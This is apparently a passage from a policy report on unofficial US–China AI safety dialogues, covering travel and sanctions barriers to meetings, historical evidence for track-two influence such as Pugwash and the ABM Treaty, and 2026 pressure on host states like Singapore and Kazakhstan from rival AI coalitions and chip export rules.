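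Chinese researchers had much at stake. According to an analysis cited by The Wire China, China presented more NeurIPS papers than the United States in 2025, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked researchers not to submit papers to the conference or work for it. It threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, which many Chinese universities use to judge researchers. The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers were resigning from conference roles.

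On 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook, NeurIPS apologised and replaced the link. In a statement on its website, it blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never intended "to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations". Huawei could submit again, but institutions on the SDN list still could not, as in earlier years.

The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said it would not count papers accepted there as representative work in its own project assessments. National academic societies could still recognise a paper's merit. The Wire China reported in April that the effects were continuing despite the apology. The hypothetical professor might therefore have less money for the flight and get less credit for his paper, even with an acceptable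 employer and a valid Australian visa.

Any American organisation that helps to run a safety meeting has to check sanctions lists, and the convener can exclude people by mistake if it uses a database broader than the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. At the Singapore exchange in May, the SDN list did not bar Huawei's contributor, but a broader database would have.

### How many people a host can bring back

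Suppose, using invented figures, that a convener invites 20 people from one country. Employers and authorities at home clear 60% of them, which leaves 12. The host gives 80% of those a visa in time, so about 10 attend (12 × 0.8 = 9.6). If the host drops its visa requirement, all 12 can come, a gain of two or three people, but the eight without clearance from home still can't attend.

The totals do not show who is missing. Suppose five of the 20 are engineers at leading AI companies and only one of them gets clearance.

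| | Invited | Cleared at home | Expected if a visa is needed | Expected without a visa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineers | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Academics | 15 | 11 | 8.8 | 11 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 9.6 | 12 |

Visa-free entry adds about two academics and almost no engineers to the meeting. Inviting more people would also raise attendance, but the extra guests would probably be those who can travel most easily.

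The host has some influence over the first step, clearance from home, because authorities care where their people are going. If only 40% got clearance because the host was an American ally, about six of the 20 would attend (20 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 6.4). With these figures, choosing a country that the home government tolerates matters more than abolishing the visa. A convener can also send invitations early, with an accurate agenda, to give every office time to approve the trip.

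### What each remedy costs in trust

Visa-free entry is the least burdensome option. Singapore and China have exempted each other's ordinary travellers from visas for stays of up to 30 days since February 2024, and Kazakhstan and China have done so since November 2023. Americans can also enter Singapore and Kazakhstan without a visa for short visits. Switzerland and Britain require visas from Chinese citizens. But visa-free entry does not remove the fear of detention. Singapore and Switzerland have extradition treaties with the United States, and neither government can promise a Chinese executive that its courts would ignore an American request.

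Attaching a meeting to a large conference, as Singapore did with ICLR in 2025, makes the trip easier to approve but leaves the convener dependent on the larger event. If a Chinese university has approved a trip only for the main conference, the extra day may count as a change of itinerary. If Chinese scientific bodies boycott the conference, the safety meeting loses guests over an unrelated dispute. Attendance is also harder to keep private, because thousands of colleagues are in the same city and may notice who is absent from the conference.

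Twin sites work well for presenting papers, since speakers can present from either city. They do little to bring rivals together if most Americans go to Atlanta and most Chinese attendees go to Sydney. A tester is unlikely to admit over video, to an audience of strangers, that her company's safeguards failed. A convener could place people from both camps at each site, but both camps would then need visas again.

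Remote attendance allows people who cannot travel at all to take part. It works well for drafting, much of which was already done through written comments in Singapore. It is much less suitable for confidential talks, because participants cannot see who else is in a caller's room or whether a phone is recording. American and Chinese security staff may also refuse to use each other's video software. Export controls still apply to calls, since an engineer can transfer controlled technology by video as easily as in person.

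The convener can also hold the meeting in China, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety did in 2024 and 2025. Chinese participants then need no exit permission, but Americans need Chinese visas, and those who work for the government also need approval to travel. Two Chinese regulations of April 2026, on supply chains and foreign sanctions, allow exit bans on foreigners as well as citizens, according to Nye and Sun. China can also refuse entry to people on its countermeasures lists. An American laboratory worried about these rules may send a retired scientist instead of the engineer who ran the tests.

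## How a meeting's conclusions reach governments and laboratories

*Transfer* is the passage of ideas from an unofficial meeting into the decisions of governments or companies. Scientists can attend a meeting and sign a joint text without influencing those decisions. Conveners often claim transfer, but outsiders find it hard to check because officials who use an idea rarely record where they got it.

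### Routes from a meeting to a decision

A meeting's conclusions usually begin to spread when a participant goes home and briefs someone. Joseph Montville, the American diplomat who coined the term "track two" in 1981, thought private contacts could explore compromises that leaders could not be seen to consider. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist who ran workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, preferred participants who were politically influential but held no office, since they could change their minds freely and people in power would still listen to them. He also saw a risk that as participants came to trust the other side more, their own side might trust them less when they returned.

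Experts may also join a government later. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists McGeorge Bundy, Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger among the members of an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960. Bundy and Wiesner soon went to work for President Kennedy, and Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969. Colin Kahl moved in the other direction, serving as a senior Pentagon official under President Biden before he led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI.

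Officials can attend in a private capacity and hear the arguments directly, but other participants may then speak more carefully. This is an example of what scholars call the autonomy dilemma, in which a dialogue closer to government has more influence but less freedom to consider new ideas.

A government can also use a meeting's text as a draft. President Eisenhower did so in 1958, when he offered to negotiate a test ban on the basis of the Geneva experts' report. Unlike most AI researchers, though, those scientists represented their governments.

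Contacts from quieter periods can also help in a crisis. In 1967, two Frenchmen linked to the Pugwash conferences of scientists carried messages between Kissinger, then a professor, and North Vietnam's leaders. The effort failed that autumn, but according to Legion Magazine's *Thinkers, scientists and negotiators*, Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, later credited it with preparing the talks that ended the war. In the 1980s, when President Reagan wanted a missile shield in space, Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues to ask whether they had changed their minds about missile defense. The physicist Frank von Hippel recounts in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that he was one of two who replied that they wanted the existing treaty strengthened.

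The political scientist Peter Haas argued that governments turn to networks of experts when they are unsure what a new technology will do. He called such a network an *epistemic community*, meaning recognised specialists who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control, arguing that American experts first persuaded their own government, which then based its negotiations with Moscow on their ideas. On this account, scientists' conferences were only one of the ways those ideas reached the Soviet Union.

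### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defences

The Pugwash conferences take their name from the Canadian village where the first one met in 1957. Researchers have studied the claim that they influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty more closely than almost any other claim of this kind. The treaty limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles, and a later agreement reduced this to one.

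American scientists argued that missile defences would make both countries less safe. If one side built them, the other could add enough warheads to overwhelm them. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would work better against a damaged enemy's retaliation than against a full attack.

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, used Russian archives and interviews to argue that Soviet scientists learned this reasoning from Americans and carried it to their leaders. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, checked his argument claim by claim and found strong evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case in January 1964, but he was more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings. Two American scientists who met him before and after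 credited the meetings. Rani found no sign that the participants invented a new policy together, since the Americans had already worked out the reasoning.

It is less certain that these scientists persuaded their leaders. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with helping to persuade the government. Evangelista found a draft memo on Pugwash's achievements, dated 24 September 1972, in Millionshchikov's papers. In it, Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty and five other agreements as results of Pugwash proposals. He valued the meetings because they brought together experts "who can unofficially inform those government bodies which deal with these problems".

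A dated memo by a participant is rare evidence, but Millionshchikov wrote this one four months after the treaty was signed, for the leaders of his own academy, about a movement he belonged to. Crediting Pugwash with six agreements also seems generous. Rani found very little evidence of scientists appealing directly to Soviet leaders, although secrecy could explain the lack of evidence.

The leaders could also follow the discussions themselves. At a 1967 conference, a Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the dispute caught the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

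### What else could explain the treaty

Soviet leaders also heard the case against missile defences from American officials. McNamara presented it to Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin at a summit in June 1967, but Kosygin rejected it. By the time the two governments negotiated, their arsenals were roughly equal, the arms race was expensive, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted an agreement that would improve relations. His advisers may also have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case the Soviet Union would lose little by giving them up. Evangelista considers none of these reasons decisive on its own.

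Rani thinks two accounts are about equally likely. In one, the Soviet leaders had lost faith in the technology and would have accepted limits anyway. In the other, they still had hopes for it, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. She nevertheless counts the case as a big win for Track 2 diplomacy. One reader of her report said this conclusion seemed stronger than the odds, and another warned against judging Track 2 by a case chosen for its success. Rani replied that she wanted to know how large the benefits can be, not how large they usually are. This may be the most favourable example available, and by her estimate the chance that the scientists were decisive is about even.

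The example may not apply to China. Evangelista points out that meetings between Soviet and American scientists were special because the two sides had few other contacts, whereas Chinese and Americans have many. Soviet leaders also respected scientists enough to give them privileged access. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the same access, and whether China's leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected.

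### What would count as proof

The fact that a decision came soon after a meeting is weak evidence that the meeting influenced it. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held 11 rounds between October 2019 and January 2025, or about one every six months. If the rounds were evenly spaced, any official decision on AI in that period would have come within about six months of one, even if the dialogue had no influence. A decision may also have been in preparation long before a meeting, as the Shanghai risk framework of July 2025 must have been.

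A citation in an official text is strong evidence that a meeting influenced it, but governments have a reason to avoid citing Track 2 meetings. They use these meetings partly because they can deny any connection with them. A participant's memo is most valuable if it predates the decision and records what the participant told an official. A change of wording can also be good evidence. If an unusual phrase appears first in a meeting's text and later in a government's, but not in the government's earlier drafts, the meeting is a likely source. A common phrase such as "human control" is weaker evidence because it could have come from many sources.

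Conveners could collect some of this evidence themselves. Chris Meserole, who helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that before its early rounds the two sides exchanged memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail. Historians could compare those memos with later official statements. A convener could also ask participants before and after each meeting what they would advise their government, and seal the answers for ten years.

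Researchers could compare the safety practices of laboratories that sent staff to a meeting with those of laboratories that did not. The laboratories most concerned about safety are probably the most likely to send staff, so researchers would also need to know each laboratory's practices before the meeting.

A link between a meeting and a decision is *documented* if a dated record shows that the meeting changed the decision. It is *plausible* if people with access to the decision makers discussed the idea beforehand, but other explanations also fit. It is *absent* if nothing beyond timing suggests it.

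### The statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

Brookings claims some of the credit. Kahl said in January 2025 that human control of nuclear launches was one of the things agreed in the dialogue with Tsinghua, and that the participants were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says the dialogue laid the groundwork. The participants certainly discussed the subject. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who designed the war games, said even their first scenarios included AI and nuclear use. But these accounts come from the organisers and do not show that a Chinese official acted on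 the discussions.

The idea did not start with them either. The United States had committed itself to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy, and Britain and France had made a similar commitment. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quotes an expert saying the White House wanted to discuss the subject with Beijing. China did not agree at the Woodside summit in November 2023. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, Biden's aides said his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, would keep talking to China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. Those official talks could by themselves explain China's change of position. The AI passage in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions the official AI dialogue and the two countries' UN resolutions, but no unofficial meeting.

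China changed its position between the two summits. Lawfare suggests that Beijing may have undervalued the idea in 2023 because an adversary proposed it. Unofficial talks could have helped overcome this, since a Chinese expert who brings the same idea home can present it as his own.

The wording also changed. The United States, Britain and France had promised human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The 2024 statement covers only the decision itself, so AI could still analyse warnings of an attack. Finding that narrower wording in a Track 2 paper from before the summit would greatly strengthen the case that the governments took it from Track 2 talks.

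New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses the statement as "low-hanging fruit", because no leader is likely to hand such a decision to a computer. That makes the statement a smaller achievement but does not explain why China held back in 2023.

### Chinese commitments and China's safety body

In May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, Zhipu AI joined 15 other companies in making voluntary safety commitments at the official summit in Seoul. Governments had asked for those commitments, and a Chinese company that wanted foreign customers had commercial reasons to sign. Chinese companies' later domestic pledge could also have followed the Seoul model.

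China's own safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua. Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying are among the people most closely associated with it, and all three had signed statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their involvement makes it plausible that the dialogues influenced the association's creation, but China also had other reasons to create it. Britain, the United States and other countries had already set up AI safety institutes, and China needed an organisation that could deal with them. In July 2024 the Communist Party had also called for a system to oversee AI safety.

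Companies' safety practices would be better evidence of a meeting's influence than the commitments they sign. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. Repeating this count each year and comparing companies that attended meetings with those that didn't could show whether attendance was associated with better practice.

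### The channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel to report serious AI incidents. People from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had recommended something similar in June, when *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) called for stronger communication about major AI incidents. Xiao Qian, who wrote that passage, is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue.

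The governments were already discussing an emergency channel, however. American officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that they were exploring one because Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, had alarmed both governments. The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and Wang had seemed serious about such a channel at Woodside in 2023. Hotlines between nuclear powers are a familiar model, so officials did not need experts to suggest one. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) describes the September channel as an American proposal that the two presidents' deputies had discussed days before. The experts may still have helped with the details or made the idea easier for Beijing to accept.

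| Case | Grade | What would document the link |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Plausible, though the change in Soviet scientists' views is documented | A record of what scientists told Soviet leaders before the negotiations |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | Plausible | A Chinese participant's memo to officials, or the same narrow wording in an earlier Track 2 text |
| Chinese companies' commitments, 2024–25 | Plausible but weak | Company drafts that changed after a meeting |
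| China's AI safety body, 2025 | Plausible | Founding papers that cite a meeting, or interviews with the officials who approved it |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Plausible but weak | An official's account of where the American proposal came from |

### Talks for show and talks for spying

Sceptics argue that unofficial meetings mainly serve governments that want to look active without giving anything up. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* finds that much of the literature overstates the impact of such talks, and that many policy practitioners see few concrete results. By September 2026, the US and Chinese governments had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued throughout that period, reaching 14 rounds, so a sceptic could say that it gave cover for official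 inaction.

Officials also worry that foreign governments will mistake unofficial talks for official ones. In his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, by the Canadian scholar Peter Jones, Shultz recalls that he was wary of such talks when he was Reagan's secretary of state. More than once, he had American diplomats tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a particular initiative.

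Spying is a more concrete risk. The Soviet government tried to use Pugwash for propaganda and to control what its delegates said, and Evangelista identifies one Soviet participant as a KGB agent. Chinese AI researchers must reportedly tell the authorities whom they met abroad, which creates a similar risk today.

David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, defended such meetings in a Brookings podcast in July 2026. He said officials have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies, but outside experts can explore ideas, which governments can then take up or deny any involvement in. His colleague Ryan Hass called the official Geneva talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. Experts who had already met their counterparts could have warned officials of this, if asked.

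Surveillance can even help a meeting's conclusions reach a government. If the KGB agent reported accurately, Soviet leaders received the American case against missile defences from someone whose loyalty they trusted. Surveillance helps only when the visitors want the other government to hear what they say. An engineer can safely explain to a Chinese audience why AI agents need an off switch, but she should not describe an unpublished method for breaking into a power company's network.

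## Pressure on host states to choose a side

A state that hosts AI meetings usually also buys American chips, trades with China and wants investment from both countries. In 2026 Washington and Beijing began using such ties to draw states into their own AI organisations. Neither has publicly told a state to stop hosting the other camp's scientists. But a host that keeps its ties to both camps may lose access to chips or investment, and giving up its ties to one would make it less useful as a bridge.

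### Who belongs to each coalition

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven signatories, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026): Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its declaration is not binding. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at a second summit in Washington in late June 2026. That brought the total to 24, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. In October the total was 25, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

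At the June summit, governments from 35 countries and regions signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, Outlook India reported. They included Pax Silica members and others that wanted to work with Washington on AI. Signing the statement brings fewer benefits than joining Pax Silica, whose members get access to shared investment projects. The signatories agreed only on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

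The San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology, which ten Pax Silica participants signed on 15 November 2026, goes further. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the text, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Besides guarding technology, the signatories promised to protect critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and communications systems, according to The Tribune's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*. They also plan five working groups, on subjects from supply chains to the security of AI systems.

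China's premier, Li Qiang, first proposed WAICO in July 2025, a year before 29 states founded it. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. In *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* (2026), Milev argues that the organisation can, even without formal authority, shape how the world uses AI, and points out that no G7 or EU country signed.

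Nine more states had joined WAICO by mid-August, bringing it to 38, ChinaTechNews reported, citing a South China Morning Post count. The count was still 38 in November, so growth may have stopped after the first month, although a count of founding members might leave out states that joined later.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2025, with 7 signatories | 16 July 2026, with 29 signatories |
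| Latest count | 25 (October 2026) | 38 (November 2026) |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Agreement creating an intergovernmental organisation |
| Main subjects | Minerals, energy, chips, data centres, investment | AI rules, technical standards, training for developing countries |
| Southeast Asian members | Singapore, Philippines | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar |
| Known to be in both (October 2026) | Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |

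AI Central argues that a country can join both Pax Silica and WAICO without contradiction, because Pax Silica deals with the physical supply chain and WAICO with rules and training. That description was fair in August, but the San Francisco working groups include one on policy frameworks and one on bringing AI into key industries, so the two organisations' subjects now overlap more.

### Washington's reason and Beijing's objection

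The clearest American explanation for this pressure comes from an unnamed official whom Reuters quoted in August 2026. The official said it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with "a competing vision for AI". *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China*, the Straits Times' version of the Reuters report, adds that Washington hopes to deny China resources in the race to build the most advanced AI.

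The worry about trust is reasonable when members share sensitive information. Partners who tell each other which ports or chip plants are vulnerable want to know who else a member is talking to. But the argument depends on what WAICO asks of its members. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) raises the question of what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether that affects any Pax Silica project. Sending officials to a WAICO training course probably gives away very little, but letting WAICO partners inspect a country's data centres might give away a good deal.

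China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". After the San Francisco Declaration, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026). Beijing also says it opposes forcing countries to choose a side, which is consistent with its ambassador inviting the United States to join WAICO.

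The objection suits China's interests as well as its principles. Most of the rich countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment already work closely with Washington, so China would lose them if every state had to pick one camp, and it gains more if states normally belong to both. A coalition whose members control the scarcest goods can more easily demand loyalty, which would explain why the American side made the demand.

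### Was the letter sent?

Reuters reported on 14 August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft urged governments to "choose deliberately" and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It also said that a country could not combine Pax Silica membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China or WAICO.

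The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department would send it or whether the text would change first. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The letter was still unsent in mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews, and The Times of Central Asia said the department had not publicly adopted the letter's position by 21 August. By early December, there still seemed to be no public report that the letter had been sent. The department could have delivered the message privately through its embassies.

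The threat of expulsion from Pax Silica can deter a member from joining WAICO even before Washington sends a letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member values joining WAICO at 5 and its place in Pax Silica at 40. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of expulsion is below 5/40, or 12.5%. A government that puts the chance at 5% would join, but if it raised its estimate to 20% after seeing a leaked draft of the letter, it would stay out.

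The membership lists fit this account but don't prove it. In late October, RUSI still knew of only one state in both organisations. AI Central reports that a person familiar with the American position took the small overlap to mean that most Pax Silica countries had declined to back China's project. But many of those countries are American allies that would probably have stayed out of WAICO anyway.

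Washington has not visibly carried out the threat either. It did not announce Kazakhstan's expulsion, and American officials kept courting the country in October. The strongest American measure of the autumn was a chip rule that was not based on the membership lists.

### The November chip rule

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy the best American chips could often rent time on them in a foreign data centre. Smugglers also moved the physical chips. In one case, according to a US indictment described in Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), they used hairdryers to transfer serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines.

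The US Commerce Department announced new rules on 16 November that took effect three days later. The rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deal with remote access in two ways.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip since 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres already above it had 90 days to get a licence.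 Programs that recommend products or videos are exempt.

Exporters also need a licence to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, five countries where the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can.

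Washington also warned that countries which "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions, more licence requirements or a downgrade in the export control system. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five. These threats are more serious than exclusion from a non-binding coalition, and there is a legal procedure for carrying them out.

The administration did not spare Pax Silica members, which suggests that it was not trying to reward loyalty. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, shows that the administration added a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates and made production harder for Israeli chip designers.

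| Country | Ties to the two coalitions | Effect of the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Founding signatory of Pax Silica; invited to WAICO | Licence for advanced chips |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil | Founding members of WAICO | Licence for advanced chips |
| Thailand | Not in Pax Silica in September 2026; not among WAICO's first 29 | Licence for advanced chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Pax Silica participant | Licence, except for deals among pre-approved companies |
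| Israel | Founding signatory of Pax Silica | Its designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so they need separate approval |

Singapore, Israel and the Emirates had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the announcement. Part of the explanation is that the State Department runs Pax Silica, while the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher limits. A host state may get different answers from different departments about what Washington expects of it.

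China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and warned of countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips.

### Access to frontier models

Washington can also restrict access to the most advanced models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone who was not a US national, AI Central reports. The order lasted about 18 days. It covered citizens of allied countries as well as rivals, so joining an American coalition would not have preserved a country's access.

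AI Central links the order to increased use of Chinese models among American firms on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Chinese models' share of the text processed rose from about 11% before February to more than 30% in later weeks, with a peak of 46%. The rise is measured from four months before the order, so the order can explain only part of it, and Chinese models were also much cheaper. Still, a company in a third country that lost access for 18 days would have had good reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup.

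### What China offers

Chinese officials lobbied Southeast Asian governments heavily before WAICO's founding and offered them "exclusive privileges" for their support, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. The Straits Times article does not specify the privileges. China has also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses, according to state media. If WAICO members get benefits that others don't, Beijing is offering its own version of the club it criticises, although it hasn't asked members to leave the American one.

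Chinese open-weight models are downloaded far more often than American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to Hugging Face figures cited by ChinaTechNews, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. Downloads are only a rough measure of how many people a model reaches, since one company's servers can download the same model many times.

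Anyone can download Qwen, whether or not their country has joined WAICO, so Beijing cannot use it to punish a state that stays out. Qwen's availability makes American threats less frightening, because a country that loses access to an American model has a decent substitute. This would change if China restricted access. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign use of some leading Chinese models, for its own security reasons.

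China has a near-monopoly on several critical minerals, and it restricted their export to retaliate against the United States in the tariff war that began in 2025. But the evidence that it has pressured third countries over AI consists mostly of lobbying and offers, while the evidence of American pressure includes rules already in force.

### Singapore

In January 2026 Singapore explained its Pax Silica membership as mutually beneficial, citing investment in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. It was later invited to WAICO. On 9 September two members of parliament asked Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, how this affected the country's position.

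Teo said Singapore was considering the invitation. She would judge any initiative by its aims, how much its members had in common, how well it fitted Singapore's existing work, and the country's overall interests. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had no position on either organisation. Teo thought comparing initiatives one to one was "less meaningful" than considering the whole relationship with each partner. She did not mention the American draft, but she rejected its premise that the two organisations were alternatives.

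That month the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media quoted analysts on what Singapore might gain or lose by joining WAICO. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said WAICO could give Singapore more influence over AI standards, if the organisation proved effective and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy said joining could reduce the risk of relying too much on the United States. But membership could make partners on the American side warier of working with Singapore, and analysts warned that Washington might restrict technology in response.

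Washington restricted chips in November even though Singapore had not joined WAICO. The immediate background was the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating over its purchases of Nvidia hardware. US investigators suspect that it diverted chips to China.

A day after the announcement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips were used there. Wong was therefore less worried about sales that passed through Singapore only on paper than about the chips that local companies and data centres need. He said his government knew where those chips were and could help American officials check them, as it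 had at Megaspeed in June 2025.

He also set a limit, saying "We are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries" (The Standard, *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips*). In practice the limit is narrow, because he promised firm action against companies that use Singapore to get around foreign controls. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement to the same effect.

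Singapore's home affairs ministry said that American investigators had done little to help its own inquiries despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Teo nonetheless met the American official in charge of export controls on 17 November, and they agreed to work out practical arrangements for "trusted access".

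Wong then spent four days in China. In Beijing on 21 November, he said Singapore wanted to remain open to technology from the United States, China and elsewhere, but conceded that some split might be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas. He and Premier Li Qiang discussed AI safety, and their governments agreed to deepen cooperation on AI and trade, according to The Straits Times' *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*.

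On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted the country "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" (The Straits Times, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). The licence requirement remained in force, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

Singapore does not appear to have announced a decision on joining WAICO by early December. Waiting does it little harm, since it can work with China directly in the meantime. Declining would disappoint Beijing, and joining during the talks on chip access would give American officials a reason to be less generous.

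The checks may affect Singapore's work as a host more than the invitation does. Chinese companies that use data centres there now know that American officials may inspect them. The effect on attendance may be small, because engineers can attend a safety meeting without renting chips. But if Singapore drafts a text about monitoring AI hardware, Chinese participants have a new reason to wonder which country would do the monitoring.

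### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later the country signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. Outlook India reported that Kazakhstan's government expected the American partnership to bring investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing.

Kazakhstan gained standing in Shanghai, where President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and spoke second at the opening of the World AI Conference, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. He said that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. RUSI's commentary similarly explains that Kazakhstan holds its double membership because it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

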